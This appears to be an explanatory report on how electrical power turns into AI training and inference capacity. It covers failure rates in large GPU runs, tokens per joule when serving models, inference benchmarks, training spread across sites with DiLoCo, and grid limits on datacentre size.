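Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs made progress 95–97% of the time. They estimate that at 100,000 GPUs, a failure occurs every 18 minutes and a restart takes 10, which leaves 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for training.

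Meta's new method restarts only the copy of the model that contains the failed GPU, while the other copies keep training. This cuts the interruption to 3 minutes and raises effective training time to 80%. Counting only losses from failures, the elasticity of computing capacity with respect to power capacity from 32,000 to 100,000 GPUs is about 0.3 with the old method and 0.84 with the new one.

The 44% figure may be too pessimistic for other clusters. The 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. At that rate, a 100,000-GPU cluster with the usual eight GPUs per server would stop about every 50 minutes, and even the old method would keep it training 80% of the time. Hardware caused about 78% of the interruptions, with GPU memory the largest single cause, so how much of the time a cluster can train depends heavily on the reliability of each new generation of chips.

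Reflection had frequent failures on a much smaller cluster of 6,144 GPUs. Its 21.9-day run needed 103 restarts, and several power faults took down its entire fleet. The median restart took about 10 minutes, but the GPUs then needed another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of their normal speed. Only 77% of the time went into steps that counted towards the final model, partly because Reflection used the cluster for other work for 1.7 days. After engineers fixed several problems, that share rose to 92% for the last fifth of the steps.

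Beam's MFU averaged 18% over all its steps, including the slow ones after restarts. Multiplying that by 77% gives about 14% of rated speed over the whole period. Calculating from the model's size and its 23.8 trillion training tokens gives nearly the same result, 13%. A forecast based on steady-state MFU would have overestimated this run's useful computing by half.

### Reinforcement learning and separate experiments

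Some of a developer's work doesn't have to happen in one tightly connected run. In reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own answers, GPUs generating different answers don't need to exchange data.

Reflection used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks of reinforcement learning and generated more than 100 million answers. About 80% of the job's resources went to generating them. When a GPU generating answers failed, the system moved its work to healthy machines while training continued. The *Beam Model Technical Report* attributes only about 16% of failures to the training part, where a failure forced the whole job to restart. When one fault disabled several racks, about 7% of the answers in a batch were lost.

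Adding GPUs to the part of the run that generates answers should increase the number of answers almost in proportion. But it doesn't make a long answer finish sooner, and the training part still has to keep up with the extra answers. Utilisation can be low because chips generating answers often wait for memory.

Synthetic data generation, in which one model writes text to train another, can be divided in the same way. Epoch AI expects reinforcement learning and synthetic data to use much of the computing in a future 10 GW cluster, and both also suit developers with chips at several sites.

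Separate experiments are even easier to divide among chips. Suppose a developer has 100,000 GPUs and a failure occurs somewhere among them every 18 minutes, as in Meta's estimate. If all of them train one model, a 10-minute restart after each failure leaves 44% of the time for training. If the developer instead trains ten models on 10,000 GPUs each, a failure stops only one run, and each run fails about once every three hours. Each run then spends about 94% of its time training, so the chips do more than twice as much work in total, although no model gets more than a tenth of it.

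## How power becomes answers when models are used

A chip that serves hundreds of users at once can generate dozens of times as many tokens per joule as the same chip serving one. So a site's power is a less reliable guide to how many people it can serve than to how fast it can calculate. The number of people it can serve also depends on how long their conversations are and how much memory the chips have.

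### Reading the input and writing the output

A language model handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it reads the input. The whole input is available from the start, so the chip can process the tokens in parallel and use each parameter it fetches from memory on thousands of them. The chip's arithmetic speed limits this phase. As the model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token in a KV cache, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new word.

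In the second phase, decoding, the model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip must read the model's parameters and the user's KV cache from memory, but it does only about two operations per parameter. With 16-bit numbers and one user, that is about one operation per byte read, far fewer than the 206 an H200 needs to keep its arithmetic circuits busy.

Operators reduce the waste by batching users. The chip reads the parameters once and uses them to write the next token for everyone in the batch. But it still has to read each user's KV cache separately.

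### One user or 240

Consider a model with 7 billion parameters on one H100. At 16 bits each, the parameters take up 14 GB. The chip has 80 GB of memory and reads it at 3.35 terabytes a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. Suppose each user's KV cache takes up 0.25 GB, which is about right for 2,000 tokens in a recent model of this size. Writing one token for every user then takes whichever of these is longer:

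memory time = (14 GB + 0.25 GB × users) ÷ 3,350 GB per second

arithmetic time = (14 × 10⁹ operations × users) ÷ (989 × 10¹² operations per second)

Golden and colleagues found that Nvidia's GPUs draw 50–60% of their rated power while decoding, so the table assumes 400 watts.

| Users | Memory time | Arithmetic time | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Tokens per joule |
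|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 ms | 0.01 ms | 235 | 235 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 4.9 ms | 0.14 ms | 203 | 2,030 | 5 |
| 60 | 8.7 ms | 0.85 ms | 116 | 6,930 | 17 |
| 240 | 22.1 ms | 3.4 ms | 45 | 10,860 | 27 |

Total output rises 46-fold from the first row to the last. Power would rise too, because the arithmetic circuits would be doing more work. But even if the chip drew its full 700 watts with 240 users, it would generate about 26 times as many tokens per joule as with one user.

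Memory bandwidth is still the limit at 240 users, and 74 of the chip's 80 GB of memory are in use. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, according to the US think tank IFP. Its memory is larger and faster, at 141 GB and 4.8 terabytes a second, so by the same formulas it could serve 368 users at 45 tokens a second each, 53% more than the H100, with no increase in rated FLOP/s. Real gains can be much smaller. In their inference test, Mayr and colleagues measured only 10% more throughput on the H200 at full power.

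Large models run on many chips at once. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a GB200 rack serving Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, to users who each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back. The rack can process new requests while it generates answers to earlier ones, which uses arithmetic circuits that would otherwise sit idle. Output rises as users are added, up to about 870. After that, arithmetic is the limit, and more users only slow everyone down. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, the rack reaches that limit at 130 users.

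Epoch AI then fitted this model to 111 benchmark runs and found that real systems got 65% of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their rated memory speed. The fitted model gives about 400,000 output tokens a second per rack. At 132 kilowatts a rack, that is about 3 tokens per joule.

### Output per megawatt against speed for each user

Operators have to choose between high total output and fast answers. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares two results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 that MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, published in November 2026.

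| Requests at once | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second | Wait for the first token (90% of requests wait no longer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 161 | 804 | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,536 | 32 | 48,929 | 9.2 seconds |

Total output is 61 times as high in the second row. If both tests used the same number of chips, and the busier chips drew at most twice the power, output per megawatt rose at least 30-fold. But few people would use a chatbot that often took nine seconds to start answering. Nexithon Technologies recommends measuring goodput, which counts only the requests that meet the operator's speed targets and so can fall while total output is still rising.

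Two current benchmarks measure this trade-off for AI agents, which work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a code editor. SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, which tests chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI. Its measures include tokens per second per megawatt and joules per token, according to SemiAnalysis's *About InferenceX*. Its agent test, AgentX, replays recorded coding sessions with their original lengths and pauses but with invented text. The first version used 393 sessions from SemiAnalysis's own work (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, *AgentX*, 2026).

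The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the other benchmark, AA-AgentPerf, which also replays coding sessions. Its main result is agents per megawatt, the number of agents a system can serve at once within set speed and waiting-time targets, divided by the system's measured power. Inputs in these sessions average about 27,000 tokens, while the median output is about 150.

Newer chip generations reportedly do far more work per megawatt. The GB300 did up to 20 times as well per megawatt as the H200 on the AA-AgentPerf benchmark, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA GB300 Shows 20x Agentic AI Performance Gain Over Hopper*. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that Vera Rubin produced up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 in Nvidia's own tests.

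These ratios depend heavily on how many tokens a second each user receives. In the 7-billion-parameter example, the H200 can serve 1.5 times as many users as the H100 at 45 tokens a second each. At 200 tokens a second, it can serve 3.6 times as many (40 users against 11). Above 235, the H100 can't serve anyone, so the ratio becomes infinite. Nvidia's 30-fold figure is a maximum, so a site whose users accept slow answers may gain much less by switching from GB300s to Vera Rubin.

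### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, an alternative to H100-equivalents for comparing chips used for inference. The index, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. It models how much of a fixed workload each type of chip could serve and expresses the result in GB300-equivalents.

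By this measure, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for agent work, although its rated 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. Based on the IT power per chip at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, the GB300 provides about 15 times as much inference per watt as the H100, compared with 1.5 times as much rated computing per watt.

Much of the difference probably comes from how many chips can share a model. A model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 500 GB. An eight-GPU H100 server has 640 GB of memory, which leaves 17.5 GB per GPU for users' KV caches. A GB300 rack has 20.7 TB, which leaves about 280 GB per GPU, or 16 times as much. Nexithon Technologies reports that the index also gives a GPU in a GB300 rack about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-GPU server, although both use the same generation of silicon.

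Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with chip sales data and finds that the world's capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Suppose the computing per watt of all these chips improved by 40% over the year. Their electrical power would then have grown by a factor of 2.6 ÷ 1.4, or about 1.9. That increase would account for 65% of the growth in computing but only 41% of the growth in agent capacity. A forecaster who assumed that agent capacity grows in line with gigawatts would have missed more than half of its growth.

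This doesn't make added power less valuable. Requests from users on different racks don't need to exchange data, so a second identical rack can serve about as many people as the first. If the chip type, software and workload stay fixed and there are enough users, the power elasticity of serving capacity should be close to 1. The number of users each megawatt can serve, however, has changed quickly.

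The 4.6-fold figure is also a modelled capacity, not a count of tokens. It assumes that all the chips run one kind of agent work, though they are also used to train models and answer short questions. It also relies on chip sales, which include some chips that operators haven't installed yet. Old chips look especially weak on this workload, so a different mix of work would give a different growth rate.

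Epoch AI's earlier model, from May 2026, projected that inference capacity would grow 3.4-fold a year for both short and long inputs, the same rate as arithmetic speed. It assumed that every chip was already in a 72-GPU rack, so it left out the gain from moving beyond eight-GPU servers. If that gain explains much of the 4.6-fold growth, the pace may not last, because operators can make the move only once.

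### Long inputs and agents that wait

Longer inputs reduce output even when the chips and their power stay the same. Epoch AI estimates how many tokens the world's GB200s and GB300s could have generated at the end of 2025 if they had all been running Kimi K2.6.

| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per request | Output tokens per second, all chips | Input and output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
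| 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 | 1,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

Output falls 40-fold from the first row to the last, but the total tokens the chips handle fall less than threefold. Most of the lost output reflects the additional input tokens they process.

The estimate assumes that the chips process every input from scratch, which is usually unnecessary for agents. At each step, an agent sends back its whole history plus a little new text, and the chips can reuse the KV cache for the history. In the AgentX runs on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. If the cache covers 95% of the input, the chips have to process only the remaining 4,400 tokens.

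How much a chip can reuse depends on its memory. Quilici and colleagues found that a B300 server running 384 agent sessions had 91% of the input it needed in GPU memory. A B200 server running 196 sessions had 73%, and fetched almost 20% of its input from slower memory. The B300 has 50% more memory, but its cache held nearly twice as many tokens because the model's parameters take up the same amount of space on both servers.

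Chips use power to repeat work when there isn't enough room for the cache. WEKA, a data storage company, and Nebius, a cloud provider, tested a B300 server with 512 agent sessions. When the server could cache only in GPU memory, 60% of its prefill work was on text it had already processed. Adding shared storage raised output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold. WEKA sells such storage, so it had reason to choose a test where storage helps a lot.

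Agents also stop to wait for tools, such as a program they have written, to finish running. The GPU can serve other agents during the wait, so a busy site loses little computing. But the waiting agent's cache still takes up memory unless the operator moves it out and later brings it back. AgentX keeps these pauses but caps any period when all sessions are idle at 10 seconds. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) describes a benchmark from the University of Edinburgh and Imperial College London that measures time spent on tools separately from time running the model.

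Most tools run on ordinary processors, which also need power. Quartz (2026) reports that chatbots needed one ordinary processor for every four to eight GPUs, while AMD, which sells both kinds of chip, sees agents moving towards one per GPU. In the 1 GW budget, each 1,200-watt GPU accounts for about 2,930 watts of site power. If tools needed another 300 watts of processors per GPU, that total would rise to about 3,350 watts, including cooling and other overheads, and the site could run about an eighth fewer GPUs.

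Koparkar cites data from OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, which indicate that agent requests also use 15 times as many tokens as simple chat requests. If all of a site's users switched from chat to agents, the site would need to produce 15 times as many tokens per watt to handle the same number of requests.

### What idle accelerators cost

Accelerators draw power even when there are no requests to serve. Golden and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on several types of accelerator and measured the power each drew as a share of its rated maximum. The last column, calculated from those figures, shows how much more energy each token takes if the accelerator is busy only a quarter of the time.

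| Accelerator | Idle | Decoding | Energy per token, compared with constant use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and H100 | 20% | 50–60% | 2.0–2.2 times |
| AMD MI300 | 20% | 80% | 1.8 times |
| Intel Gaudi, first generation | 30% | 45–60% | 2.5–3.0 times |
| SambaNova SN-30 | 40% | 75% | 2.6 times |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 80% | 100% | 3.4 times |

The Cerebras system generated tokens more than four times as fast as an H100, so it can still be efficient when it has enough work. It used the same energy per token as a 32-GPU H100 cluster when it was busy 34% of the time.

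The comparison is somewhat unfair to Cerebras and SambaNova. Golden and colleagues measured those two systems at the power supply, which covers the whole system, but measured Nvidia and AMD GPUs with the chips' own sensors, which leave out fans and ordinary processors. An H100 server has about 575 watts of such equipment per GPU. If all of it kept running at full power, the server would draw 56% of its maximum power when idle, instead of 20%. The true figure is probably between the two, since fans slow down when chips are cool.

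### Gains from chips, software and smaller models

Reports of more tokens per watt often combine several kinds of progress. This identity helps to separate them:

answers per joule = useful operations per joule ÷ operations per answer

Better chips raise the first term, computing per watt, and so does serving software that keeps the same chips busier. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) claims three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, on the same B200 GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that another program, TileRT, gave each user up to 500 tokens a second on a single B200 server, about three times as many as a GB300 rack with conventional software. Chip benchmarks therefore also depend on the software used. In one comparison, Quilici and colleagues found that AMD's MI355X matched the B200 on output per dollar until vLLM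 updates in August 2026 put the B200 ahead.

In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all of them in one pass, so it reads its parameters from memory once for several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total throughput by a factor of 1.6 to 2. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) reports a much bigger gain from a similar method on the GB300, with the cost per million tokens falling from $2.35 to $0.11. That comparison is at 150 tokens a second per user, which is probably close to the system's top speed without the method.

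Reusing the KV cache mainly lowers the second term, because the chip does fewer operations for the same answer. Smaller models lower it too. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token and Reflection's Beam uses 23 billion, so Beam needs roughly half as many operations per token. A site that switched from V4 Pro to Beam might generate about twice as many tokens with the same power. Its chips would be no more efficient, though, and its users would benefit only if Beam's answers were good enough.

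Storing parameters in fewer bits is harder to classify because the benefit depends partly on the chip. An H100 running a 4-bit model has less data to read for each token, but it has no 4-bit arithmetic circuits, so only newer chips can also do the calculations faster. Comparing an H100 running an 8-bit model with a GB300 running a 4-bit one therefore combines a gain from the chip with a gain from the format.

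## Why AI computing gathers in large high-power sites, and when it can be spread out

Chips have to be close together only when they share a training run, and even a training run can span 1,000 km while losing about 4% of its speed. Companies still prefer large sites, partly because one big site is simpler to build and run than several small ones and can be used for any kind of work. The main reason to spread out is that few places on the grid can supply several gigawatts.

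### What chips gain from short links

A signal takes about 5 microseconds to travel 1 km through optical fibre, so it crosses a building in around a microsecond but takes 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km. The effect of that delay depends on how often the chips exchange data. With data parallelism, distant groups of chips exchange gradients only once per training step. If two groups 1,000 km apart split every matrix multiplication instead, and each step required 400 consecutive exchanges, the delays would add 2 seconds to each step.

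*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta split its training runs across buildings when they outgrew a single one. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 in several. It kept tensor parallelism and the exchanges between experts inside one zone of a building, ran pipeline parallelism between zones, and used only data parallelism between buildings. Only 11.3% of the traffic went between buildings.

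The chips that most need short links therefore fit inside one building. With the overheads used in the 1 GW budget, a building with 30,000 GB200s needs about 90 MW. The need for short links alone therefore justifies sites of around 100 MW, but not sites of several gigawatts.

A larger site gives developers more choice of training method. Any method that works across distant sites also works inside one, but some methods work only inside a single site. Epoch AI therefore considers single sites the safer choice in case training methods change. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the company's Fairwater datacentres, which put hundreds of thousands of GPUs on one network and stack racks on two floors to shorten the cables.

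Training runs that span buildings also need more tuning. Li and colleagues found that a better arrangement could make training up to 65% faster than Meta's production settings, and that the best arrangement depends on the model. Data parallelism between buildings suits models that use all their parameters for every token. Models with many experts have far more gradients to exchange, so pipeline parallelism between buildings can suit them better.

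### Cost and convenience

Shared cooling saves energy for any kind of computing work. SemiAnalysis describes a Google campus where one water system serves three buildings and can remove almost 200 MW of heat. The system runs without chillers for most of the year, which enabled a PUE of 1.1 in 2023. But 200 MW was enough to get that saving, so shared cooling isn't a reason to build a gigawatt site.

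A single campus also needs only one set of permits and one workforce, while a company with several sites has to deal with different local rules and find skilled workers in each place. Epoch AI adds that fibre is cheap, but permits to run it across state lines would be complex to arrange.

Chips at one site can easily switch between jobs. Microsoft designed Fairwater for first-stage training, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, so the chips can stay busy as needs change. A developer with ten unconnected sites could run ten medium-sized jobs at once, but could not combine the sites to run one large job.

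Epoch AI calls frontier training a key driver of the size of the largest datacentres, but it estimates that training, experiments and inference each use roughly a third of AI power. Inference and most experiments can run at separate sites, so about a third of the power goes to the work that gains most from a very large site. Training is a reason to have some very large sites, and cost and convenience explain why companies also put so much other work in them.

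Individual AI sites are still getting larger. Mitchell (2026), in *NVIDIA backs Ohio AI campus for OpenAI at PORTS-Pike*, reports a deal for an initial 4.25 GW at one Ohio campus, with OpenAI as the tenant. Epoch AI reports that the developer Crusoe designed a 1.8 GW campus in Wyoming, which Crusoe says could expand to 10 GW.

### A 10 GW training run over 23 sites

In October 2025, Epoch AI worked out whether a company could do a 10 GW training run without a 10 GW site. Its hypothetical design puts datacentres beside 23 gas power stations in the eastern United States, from Illinois to Georgia, and joins them with a 4,800 km ring of fibre. Each station has between 307 and 779 MW to spare.

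The sites use data parallelism and add up their gradients by passing pieces of them around the ring, with each site adding its own share, until all of them have the total. The design has to keep this exchange short compared with the time the chips spend calculating:

1. The model has 72 trillion parameters, uses 4 trillion of them for each token and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. That takes about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 100 times as many as Grok 4.
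2. The sites hold 51,000 GB200 racks, each rated at 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At 30% utilisation, they finish in about 100 days.
3. Each batch has 1.1 billion tokens, close to the estimated critical batch size. The run therefore has about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each.
4. Epoch AI allows 250 milliseconds for each exchange, about 5% of a step.
5. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients come to 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits), and each link in the ring has to carry about that much per step. At 6 petabits a second (Pbps), this takes 190 milliseconds.
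6. The trip through 4,800 km of fibre adds 24 milliseconds, and the switches add less than one.

The total is about 220 milliseconds, so the exchange would add 4.6% to the training time, or less than five days. This assumes that the chips stop calculating during the exchange. They could instead send the gradients for the model's last layers while still working on the earlier ones, which would reduce the delay.

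A 6 Pbps link has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but it is affordable on land. Laying fibre costs about $53,000 a kilometre, and the 120 fibre pairs add only $6,700. The ring would cost about $290 million and its switches another $120 million. The $410 million total is less than 0.2% of the roughly $240 billion cost of the buildings and racks.

The slowdown from spreading training across sites would barely weaken the link between power and computing. If a company went from one 1 GW site to ten and training slowed by 5%, its useful computing would grow 9.5-fold, an elasticity of 0.98 with respect to power.

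### Which assumptions carry the result

The batch size matters most, because it determines how long the chips can work before they have to exchange gradients. The next table shows the design recalculated with one change at a time.

| Change to the design | Time per step | Time per exchange | Added training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 s | 0.22 s | 4.6% |
| Batch of 356 million tokens | 1.5 s | 0.22 s | 14% |
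| Batch of 63 million tokens, as in DeepSeek-V3 | 0.27 s | 0.22 s | 80% |
| Twice as many parameters, with the same number used per token | 4.8 s | 0.41 s | 8.6% |
| Fibre delay twice as long | 4.8 s | 0.24 s | 5.1% |

The 356 million figure comes from the lower of the two published fits for critical batch size, so it is a realistic alternative. Links four times as fast would cut the added time back to 4.7%, for roughly another $450 million. But each site's two links would then need 48 Pbps, and the servers at the smallest site can send only 44 Pbps.

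The design also still works if the chips run further below their rated speed. Recent large runs achieved about 20% of their chips' rated 8-bit speed, rather than 30%. At 20%, the run would take 150 days, but each step would last 7.1 seconds and the exchange would add only 3% to it. If chips were instead twice as fast at the same power, and the model stayed the same, each step would take 2.4 seconds and the exchange would add about 9%.

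Failures are a bigger problem. Meta's estimate of one failure every 18 minutes among 100,000 GPUs implies one every 30 seconds among the 3.7 million GPUs in this design. A run that stopped for 10 minutes after each failure would make almost no progress. A single 10 GW site would have the same problem, but in the ring, the links between cities can also fail.

The design also depends on the power being available. Epoch AI chose stations that are idle most of the time, such as Rock Springs in Maryland, which produces only 2% of its potential output in a year. But such stations are there to meet peak demand, and a datacentre that runs around the clock would need their power at those times too. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds effectively no spare capacity in the US as a whole, only pockets of it in some regions.

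Epoch AI treats the stations as a rough guide to where power might be available and doubts that these particular ones could supply so much. Their spare capacity totals 10,031 MW, so losing any one of them would leave the run short of power. The network calculation is much more convincing than the assumption about power supply. The run would probably need new power stations or an agreement to cut the datacentres' demand at peak times.

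### Training runs that have already crossed sites

Developers already train models across several buildings, but the distances and losses they have disclosed are mostly for runs far below 10 GW. Lockwood's *multicluster training* collects their statements. Google trained its first Gemini model at more than one site, grouping its TPUs into units of 4,096 and using data parallelism between units. OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster.

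Epoch AI guesses that Gemini 2.5 was trained in two to four nearby buildings with a combined power of 20–200 MW. Today's largest sites could easily hold a run of that size, so the run shows that splitting training across buildings works, but not how well it would work at several gigawatts.

In a published comparison, NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago, then on the same number split between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. Each site added up its own gradients first, so only the totals had to cross the long link, and the chips kept calculating while the data travelled. The split run achieved over 96% of the single-site throughput, and model FLOPs utilization (MFU) fell from 51% to 49%.

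If a second site of equal size caused the same loss, doubling the power would increase useful computing 1.92-fold, an elasticity of 0.94. Nvidia, which sells the networking equipment for such runs, doesn't give the speed of the link, so it's hard to tell how much bandwidth this result required.

The test also provides a check on Epoch AI's figure for the delay. A round trip of 2,000 km should take 10 milliseconds at the speed of light in fibre, but Nvidia measured 21, presumably because the cable doesn't run straight and the equipment adds time. If the 4,800 km ring had twice the expected delay, the exchange would still take slightly under 250 milliseconds.

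Microsoft is linking data centres over longer distances because large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any single facility, according to the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. Its Atlanta Fairwater site began operating in October 2025 with a direct connection to the one in Wisconsin. Microsoft installed more than 120,000 miles of new fibre across the United States in a year.

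A Microsoft executive quoted by Lockwood put the network's capacity at up to 400 terabits a second, one-fifteenth that of a link in Epoch AI's design. Even if all that capacity connected just two sites, sending the 72-trillion-parameter model's gradients would take 2.9 seconds and make each step about 60% longer. For a 2-trillion-parameter model, it would take 0.08 seconds. Microsoft's network could therefore support a large run today, but it would need much more capacity for the 10 GW run.

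Smaller companies can now rent chips that work together across sites. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a service that joins two datacentres 83 km apart and presents them to customers as one cluster. At that distance, the fibre delay is only 0.4 milliseconds each way.

### Synchronising less often

Companies without such fast links can make the sites exchange data less often. In DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, every site starts from the same parameters and trains alone for H steps. The sites then compare how far their parameters have moved:

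average change = (1 ÷ M) × sum over M sites of (old parameters − site's new parameters)

They use this average to update the shared model with momentum, so part of each update carries over into the next. Every site then continues from the new shared model. The sites exchange data only once every H steps, which cuts the total data sent by a factor of H.

DiLoCo isn't equivalent to ordinary training, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) notes that DiLoCo's inventors could wait up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. But quality falls as the number of sites rises. Going from one site to eight had about the same effect as training with a third less computing.

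By that measure, eight equal sites do 5.3 times as much useful training as one, an elasticity of 0.80. If the loss of efficiency kept growing at the same rate, 23 sites would need about 1.8 times as much computing as a single site to get the same result, and 10,000 sites would need 6 times as much. A company that can afford dedicated fibre is better off exchanging gradients at every step and accepting a delay of about 5%.

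Newer versions appear to lose much less. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) divide the model into 24 fragments and send one at each step while the chips keep calculating. No group of chips waits for another. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived and gives more weight to groups that have processed more data.

In one experiment, researchers trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, once in the ordinary way and once with eight separate groups of chips. The average score on text tests was 70.1 for ordinary training and 69.8 for the eight-group method. On image tests, the scores were 58.7 and 58.8.

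Another of their results helps convert that gap into an equivalent loss of computing. A model trained the ordinary way with about one-twentieth of the computing scored 10 points lower on text. At that rate, a 1.5-fold loss of computing would lower the score by about 1.4 points, and a drop of 0.3 points corresponds to a loss of less than 10%. Repeated runs also differed by about 0.3 points, so the true loss could be zero.

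The largest model in the paper has only 9 billion parameters. In a bigger test, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2–5 gigabits a second (Douillard, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation. A simulation with eight datacentres needed 0.84 gigabits a second instead of 198. Frontier models are many times larger, and nobody has published a comparable result for one.

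Splitting chips into separate groups also limits the damage from failures, because a broken chip stops only its own group. Douillard and colleagues simulated the share of time chips would spend on useful steps if each chip failed once a year. The last column of the table adds the elasticity of useful computing with respect to the number of chips.

| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips | Elasticity, 150,000 to 2.4 million |
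|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72% | 27% | 18% | 0.50 |
| Ordinary training that can continue without the failed chips | 88% | 58% | 40% | 0.72 |
| 8 separate groups | 98% | 88% | 80% | 0.93 |
| 16 separate groups | 99% | 93% | 86% | 0.95 |

The simulated chips fail more than three times as often as the GPUs in Meta's estimate, so actual losses should be smaller. A developer could use the method with all the groups in one giant datacentre, which makes very large single sites more attractive too.

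The method also makes good use of chips that are free for only part of the day. In one test, four times as many chips were available for half of the run's computing, which would ideally cut the training time to 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4, or 62.5%, of the original. The new method took 62%, while ordinary training took 80% because it lost time whenever chips joined or left.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a 2026 ICML paper, points out that the original DiLoCo method's exchanges need a lot of bandwidth and that one slow site can hold up the others. The paper proposes letting sites reach only approximate agreement. This kept chips busier in tests on models of up to a billion parameters, but too little agreement can make training less stable.

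### Training over the public internet

DiLoCo also lets volunteers and small companies pool their chips over ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 over typical home connections, which upload about 60 megabits a second, would take 5,000 years with ordinary data parallelism instead of DiLoCo.

Developers have cut the time that sites spend exchanging updates to a practical length for smaller models. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens. Its sites worked alone for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates compressed to 8 bits per parameter. Later runs could train much larger models by sending even less data and exchanging it during the calculations. Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth probably won't limit these runs.

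The number of chips is a harder limit. By the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth as much as the largest frontier runs. The biggest active network achieved 9 × 10¹⁷ useful FLOP/s, while Microsoft's Atlanta site could reach about 3 × 10²⁰, more than 300 times as much.

Training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and frontier runs about 5-fold. At those rates, the gap would close in five to six years. But Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies can collect enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, enough for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The world's Bitcoin-mining equipment cost about $30 billion, which would buy an AI site of around a gigawatt.

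From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that internet networks could grow another 30 to 3,000 times, but it does not expect them to reach the frontier this decade. These networks could use electricity that already reaches homes and small datacentres, so they need few new grid connections. They lack enough accelerators and people willing to lend them, which extra power at a large site would not fix.

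### Why the grid favours smaller sites

Large grid connections can take years. Epoch AI reports that requests for 200 MW or more take over 55 months to process, and CSIS reports waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest datacentre market. Training datacentres can be built where power is available sooner, since they don't need to be near users. CSIS notes that Louisiana and Mississippi had no datacentre capacity before they attracted multi-gigawatt projects.

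Splitting a site doesn't necessarily avoid the wait. All 23 sites in Epoch AI's design would draw more than 300 MW, so each would still count as a large request. Keeping each site below 200 MW would take more than 50 of them. The design saves time only where existing power stations and lines can serve the datacentres without major upgrades.

Transmission lines limit how big a site can be. The highest-capacity power corridors in the United States, which have two 765-kilovolt circuits, carry 6–7 GW over long distances. A 10 GW campus would therefore need at least two such corridors, unless it had its own power stations. China, India and the European Union have high-voltage direct-current lines, some of which carry more than 10 GW.

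Utilities also worry about being left with equipment that nobody pays for. To supply a multi-gigawatt site, a utility may have to build lines and substations that it pays off over many years. If demand for AI falls or the customer goes bankrupt, the utility could find it very hard to find another buyer for 5 GW in the same place. A utility supplying a 300 MW datacentre has less to lose and can replace the customer more easily. Epoch AI suggests this worry is one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on larger partners to build datacentres for them.

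A sudden change in demand at one very large site is also harder for the grid to absorb than the same change spread over several regions. Li and colleagues write that limits like these are already forcing Meta to plan for training across regions that are sometimes more than 200 km apart.

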